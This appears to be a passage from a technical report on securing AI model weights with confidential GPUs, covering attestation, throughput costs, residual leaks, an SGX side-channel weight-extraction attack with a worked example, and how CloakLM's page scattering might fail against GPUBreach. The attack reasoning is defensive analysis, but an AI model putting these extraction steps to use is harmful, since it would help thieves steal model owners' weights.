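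*NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) explains how attestation works on an H100. NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into each GPU during manufacture. The GPU signs a report containing 64 records, each with a fingerprint of some part of its firmware or settings. A checking program in the VM follows a chain of five certificates from the GPU up to NVIDIA, asks NVIDIA whether it has revoked any of them, and compares the fingerprints with NVIDIA's list of correct values. The program uses its own copy of NVIDIA's top certificate, because a compromised driver could supply a false one.

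This check runs inside the VM, so the company also needs attestation from the processor that the VM is running the right software. Attestation shows that the software is the expected version, but that version may still have flaws.

The host can read the staging buffer, but the data in it is encrypted. Each message carries an authentication code that exposes any change. The VM and the GPU also count their messages, so the receiver rejects an old message that someone sends again. On the H100, the VM and the GPU use 44 separate keys for different kinds of traffic.

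Gu and colleagues also tested how much of a confidential H100 the host could still read. They checked about four million fields in the GPU's control registers, and 99.78% returned zero. Another 1,042 fields returned values, and the researchers asked NVIDIA to explain their purpose.

### Which confidential GPUs customers can rent

In the modes that Nertney and Mandakolathur describe, a confidential VM gets one or more whole GPUs to itself. This rules out attacks from a program on the same GPU, but so does renting a whole GPU without confidential computing. Encryption adds protection against a neighbour who has broken into the host and against the provider's staff.

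Google Cloud offers a confidential VM with one H100 and an Intel TDX processor. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) tested this machine in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*. In 2024, Microsoft introduced a comparable Azure machine with one H100 and an AMD processor. AWS's Nitro Enclaves protect programs on the processor but cannot access a GPU. A customer who wants NVIDIA's confidential mode on AWS would have to ask whether any machine type supports it.

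The 16 GB reference model fits on one H100. Larger models may need several GPUs connected by NVLink. Hopper has a mode that gives all eight GPUs in a server to one confidential VM but leaves the NVLink traffic between them unencrypted. Blackwell encrypts that traffic.

Protection can also depend on who makes the chip. Google's AI chips, called TPUs, do not yet support confidential computing, according to *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a personal newsletter by elsiejang1. An owner who serves copies of a model on several kinds of chip has to protect every copy, because a thief can get the model by stealing any one of them.

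### How much slower a confidential GPU is

Confidential mode barely slows the GPU's calculations. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) measured matrix multiplication on a Blackwell B300 at 99.8% of its normal speed. Most of the slowdown comes from communication between the VM and the GPU, so its size depends heavily on the serving software.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) has the most detailed measurements on Blackwell. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in the technology. The table compares the results for serving language models.

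| Study | Hardware | Model and software | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Mistral-7B | 15.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 17.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen3-8B, standard software | 34% to 39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen2.5-72B, modified software | Mostly about 1% or less, 6.5% at worst |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, modified software | About 3% |
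| Yin and Wang | RTX Pro 6000 and B300 | Various | 13% to 27% |

Wang and colleagues report their losses as 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide the difference by the slower speed, while the table divides it by the normal speed. Users also waited longer for an answer to begin, by 21.8% with Mistral and 27.8% with Qwen. The confidential machine reached its maximum throughput for Qwen at about 32 simultaneous requests, compared with 40 on the ordinary one. Wang and colleagues suggest planning for 15% to 25% more capacity and then testing with real traffic.

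Much of the slowdown comes from sending the GPU commands to start tasks. Asad and Grunseid found that each command took about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode, because the VM and GPU had to encrypt and check it. One common serving program sent about 185 commands for each step of generating text. That added roughly 2.3 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.5, and throughput fell from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second.

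Software can avoid most of this slowdown by recording a sequence of tasks once and then launching it with a single command. In a test program with about 181 tasks per step, confidential mode made each step take 2.41 times as long when the program launched the tasks separately, but only 1.04 times as long when it launched them together. Standard serving software also waited for each result to be copied to the VM before continuing. Asad and Grunseid moved this copying to a background task, which most serving programs did not yet do.

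Encrypted traffic between GPUs is harder to avoid. On eight B200s, throughput fell by 14.4% with 256-token answers but by only 1.1% with 2,048-token answers. Processing the prompt requires the most communication, and it is a smaller share of the work when the answer is longer. Training, which exchanges data between GPUs constantly, took 11% to 24% longer.

Loading a model is much slower too. In one test, data moved from the VM to the GPU at 3.5 GB per second instead of 51.6. At those speeds, the reference model would take 4.6 seconds to load instead of 0.3. This hardly matters if the model then runs for weeks, but a service that constantly swaps models in and out would be delayed each time.

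NVIDIA reports minimal slowdowns in its own tests of serving Qwen 3.5 on Blackwell. Judging by the other measurements, well-tuned software could achieve this, but a company that turns on confidential mode without tuning its software could lose a third of its capacity.

### What confidential mode leaves exposed

Gu and colleagues examined the security of the system and found that the GPU protects its memory only with access rules, leaving the weights there unencrypted. NVIDIA reasons that a thief would have to open the chip's packaging and tap the connections inside to get around those rules, which it considers impractical. But if a flaw in the GPU let an attacker's request through, the attacker would get readable weights. Asad and Grunseid state that the weights stay encrypted in GPU memory, but they did not examine the system's security.

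Confidential mode also exposes some information about the traffic. Gu and colleagues found that the staging buffer contains unencrypted addresses and message headers, which can reveal the type of command the driver sent. They also timed 4,394 small transfers and found that those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 256 bytes or less. An attacker needs access to the host's memory to exploit either leak, and neither reveals weights. The researchers recommend encrypting the headers and making the transfers take the same time.

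NVIDIA disables performance counters in confidential mode, which removes one source of information for a spy. But the side-channel section of its white paper mostly covers the small computer on a server's main board that technicians use for remote repairs. In that section, NVIDIA does not promise protection from timing attacks through the processor's caches.

A VM with encrypted memory can still share the processor's last-level cache with other VMs, so an attack such as Cache Telepathy might reveal the layer sizes of a model that runs on that processor.

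### Recovering weights from an SGX enclave

*Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (Spielman, Oswald and colleagues, 2025) showed that a side channel can reveal precise weights from a confidential environment. The attack targeted Intel SGX, an older technology that protects a single program, called an enclave, even from the machine's operating system. Intel has dropped SGX from consumer processors but still supports it on servers.

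A neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function. Many activation functions use the exponential function, and the code that computes exponentials often skips steps for some inputs. For example, it stops early if the input is so large that the result would not fit in the number format.

The attacker in this study controls the operating system and can interrupt the enclave after every instruction and see which memory page it is using, but not the page's contents. By counting instructions, the attacker can tell whether the function took a shortcut, and therefore whether its input was above or below a known threshold.

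Take a neuron with one input *x*, a weight *w* and a bias *b*. The attacker tries different values of *x*, halving the remaining range each time, until it finds the point where the code changes its path. At that point

*w* × *x* + *b* = threshold

Suppose the code changes its path at sums of 90 and −90, and the attacker reaches these sums with inputs of 28 and −32. The inputs differ by 60 and the sums by 180, so the weight is 3. The bias is therefore 90 − 3 × 28 = 6. A neuron with 11 inputs has 12 unknown values, 11 weights and a bias, so the attacker needs at least 12 such equations.

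The researchers' main victim was a small network that predicted insurance costs. Its first layer had 100 neurons with 11 inputs each, for a total of 1,200 weights and biases. After about 20 queries for each of these values, the average error was 0.8%, although the worst value was still off by about 450%. After 55 queries for each, the average error was about 0.04% and the worst was about 15%. Without the preparation, the shorter attack needed

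12 values per neuron × 100 neurons × 20 queries = 24,000 queries

In one example from the study, 1,439 queries took 953 seconds. At that speed, 24,000 queries would take about 4.4 hours and leak roughly 0.3 bytes per second. Applying this rate to the reference model would be misleading because the method worked fully only on the first layer.

Deeper layers are harder to attack because the attacker cannot choose their inputs directly. The sigmoid function, for example, outputs only numbers between 0 and 1, which may be too small to push the next neuron past a threshold. In a second test network, the researchers found 35 equations with only five unknown values for a neuron in the second layer, but could not solve them because they did not know whether each equation belonged to the positive or the negative threshold. Language models also use functions based on the exponential, but the researchers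 did not test a transformer.

This attacker is much stronger than an ordinary neighbour, who cannot interrupt another customer's program after each instruction. A neighbour could gain this control by first taking over the host, which confidential computing is meant to withstand. Other researchers have shown similar instruction-by-instruction control over VMs protected by Intel TDX and AMD SEV. Spielman and colleagues think a very precise cache attack might work without control of the operating system, but they did not test one. The attack applies to code on the processor, not to activation functions that run on a confidential GPU.

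### Code that does not depend on its data

Developers can prevent this leak by writing data-independent code, also called constant-time code, which cryptographers use to protect keys. For example, ReLU, a common activation function, replaces negative numbers with zero. A program can do this by checking whether the number is negative and jumping to different instructions depending on the result. A data-independent version runs the same instructions every time, including one that selects either the number or zero without a jump.

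Spielman and colleagues found both leaky and safe code in common machine-learning libraries. The safe code was mostly a by-product of optimizing for speed. In TensorFlow's library for small devices, whether relu leaked depended on a compiler setting. PyTorch's sigmoid leaked. Its softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, was safe only when the processor reported that it supported certain vector instructions, which work on several numbers at once. In an SGX enclave, an attacker who controls the operating system could falsify that report and make PyTorch use the leaky version.

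Vector instructions work best without jumps, so fast libraries often avoid jumps anyway. Data-independent code may therefore add little overhead to simple functions. The overhead is higher when a secret determines which memory a program reads. A program can hide which entry of a 1,000-entry table it needs by reading all 1,000. More elaborate methods disguise the choice by moving data around and adding decoy reads. Spielman and colleagues call the overhead of these methods prohibitive but did not measure it.

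Even data-independent code can leak if the same instruction takes longer for some values than for others, as on Intel's matrix unit. Other defences only make the SGX attack harder. Intel's AEX-Notify prevents an attacker from reliably interrupting an enclave after each instruction, but developers must opt in, and it does not hide every use of a memory page. The model's owner can also reject extreme inputs and limit the number of queries.

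### How CloakLM scatters the weights

CloakLM addresses a weakness in how serving software stores a model. PyTorch reserves large blocks of GPU memory in advance because allocating many small pieces would be slow. It then loads the layers in order, usually into neighbouring pages of 2 MB each. A thief with a raw copy of the memory can use this order to work out where each layer begins and ends.

Jain and colleagues change this in three ways, with about 300 lines of code added to PyTorch and the serving program vLLM:

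- CloakLM sends harmless extra traffic over the PCIe connection, which leaves less capacity for a thief to copy data and makes recorded traffic harder to interpret.
- It loads the layers in random order, so neighbouring addresses no longer belong to neighbouring layers.
- It moves the weights to scattered physical pages when the model starts, and can move them again later. It updates the page table each time, so the model's own program still finds every weight at the same address.

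The researchers tested Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and two Qwen 3 models (14 and 30 billion) on NVIDIA L40S GPUs. With the standard software, 91% of the Llama model's address ranges and 96% of the smaller Qwen model's were in neighbouring physical pages. CloakLM reduced these shares to 2.4% and 1.6%.

CloakLM did not measurably slow answers when it moved the pages as often as once every 1,500 text-generation steps, but more frequent moves slowed the service. Each move took about 1.5 seconds per GPU, and the extra PCIe traffic added 9 to 36 seconds to loading, depending on the model's size.

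To test CloakLM, the researchers copied GPU memory with a modified driver and tried to reassemble the model. They assumed the thief knew the model's architecture and had one correct answer to check against. With the standard software, they rebuilt up to 11 GB of a Llama model in about eight hours. With CloakLM, they could not rebuild even a 64 MB model in that time.

A 64 MB model fills 32 pages of 2 MB, which can be arranged in about 2.6 × 10^35 ways, far too many for a thief to try. But if the stolen model is a fine-tuned version of a public one, the thief may not have to. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so the thief could try to work out the order by comparing each scattered page with every page of the public version. The reference model would fill about 7,600 pages, so this would take roughly 58 million comparisons, which a computer can do quickly. Jain and colleagues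 did not test this method.

Small adapters may also be easier to reassemble. An 8.3 MB adapter would fill about four pages, so a thief who found them among everything else in memory would have only 24 possible orders to try.

The researchers also tested CloakLM against Hermes, an attack that requires physical access to the PCIe connection. They simulated the attack from recorded transfers and used a small image classifier instead of a language model. Loading the layers in random order reduced the stolen classifier's accuracy from about 90% to 50%, no better than guessing between its two categories. This result supports shuffling, but it is weak evidence that shuffling would protect large models.

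### A thief who can read the page tables

CloakLM may not protect against GPUBreach, the bit-flipping attack that copied about 16 GB of a neighbour's weights in 1.5 minutes. Jain and colleagues assume that attackers cannot read the mapping from a program's addresses to physical pages, but a GPUBreach attacker can read all of the GPU's memory, including the page tables that contain this mapping. No one appears to have tested CloakLM against GPUBreach, so the rest of this comparison is inference.

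Scattering the pages would probably not stop the thief. The victim's page table has to list the pages in the right order for the model to run, and the thief could find that table and follow it. Moving the pages regularly would complicate the copying, because after each move the thief would have to read the table again and recopy some pages. If each step took 20 milliseconds and CloakLM moved the pages every 1,500 steps, it would move them about three times during a 90-second copy.

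The layers would still be in random order, because that order also applies to the addresses that the model's own program uses. For a fine-tuned public model, the thief could identify each layer by comparing it with the original. A secret architecture would be harder to reconstruct, though the GPU's memory might also contain the instructions that determine which layer runs next.

The extra PCIe traffic would slow the theft but probably not prevent it. In Jain and colleagues' test, it increased the time to copy 48 GB from about 45 seconds to just over eight minutes. At that rate, roughly 100 MB per second, a thief could still copy the reference model in less than three minutes.

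The same weakness may extend beyond GPUBreach. NVIDIA's GPUs keep their page tables in the same memory as the weights, so a thief who copies all of that memory, by any method, may have the mapping too. Jain and colleagues tested CloakLM against a thief who ignored the mapping. Its protection would be much weaker against one who knew how to find and read the page tables.
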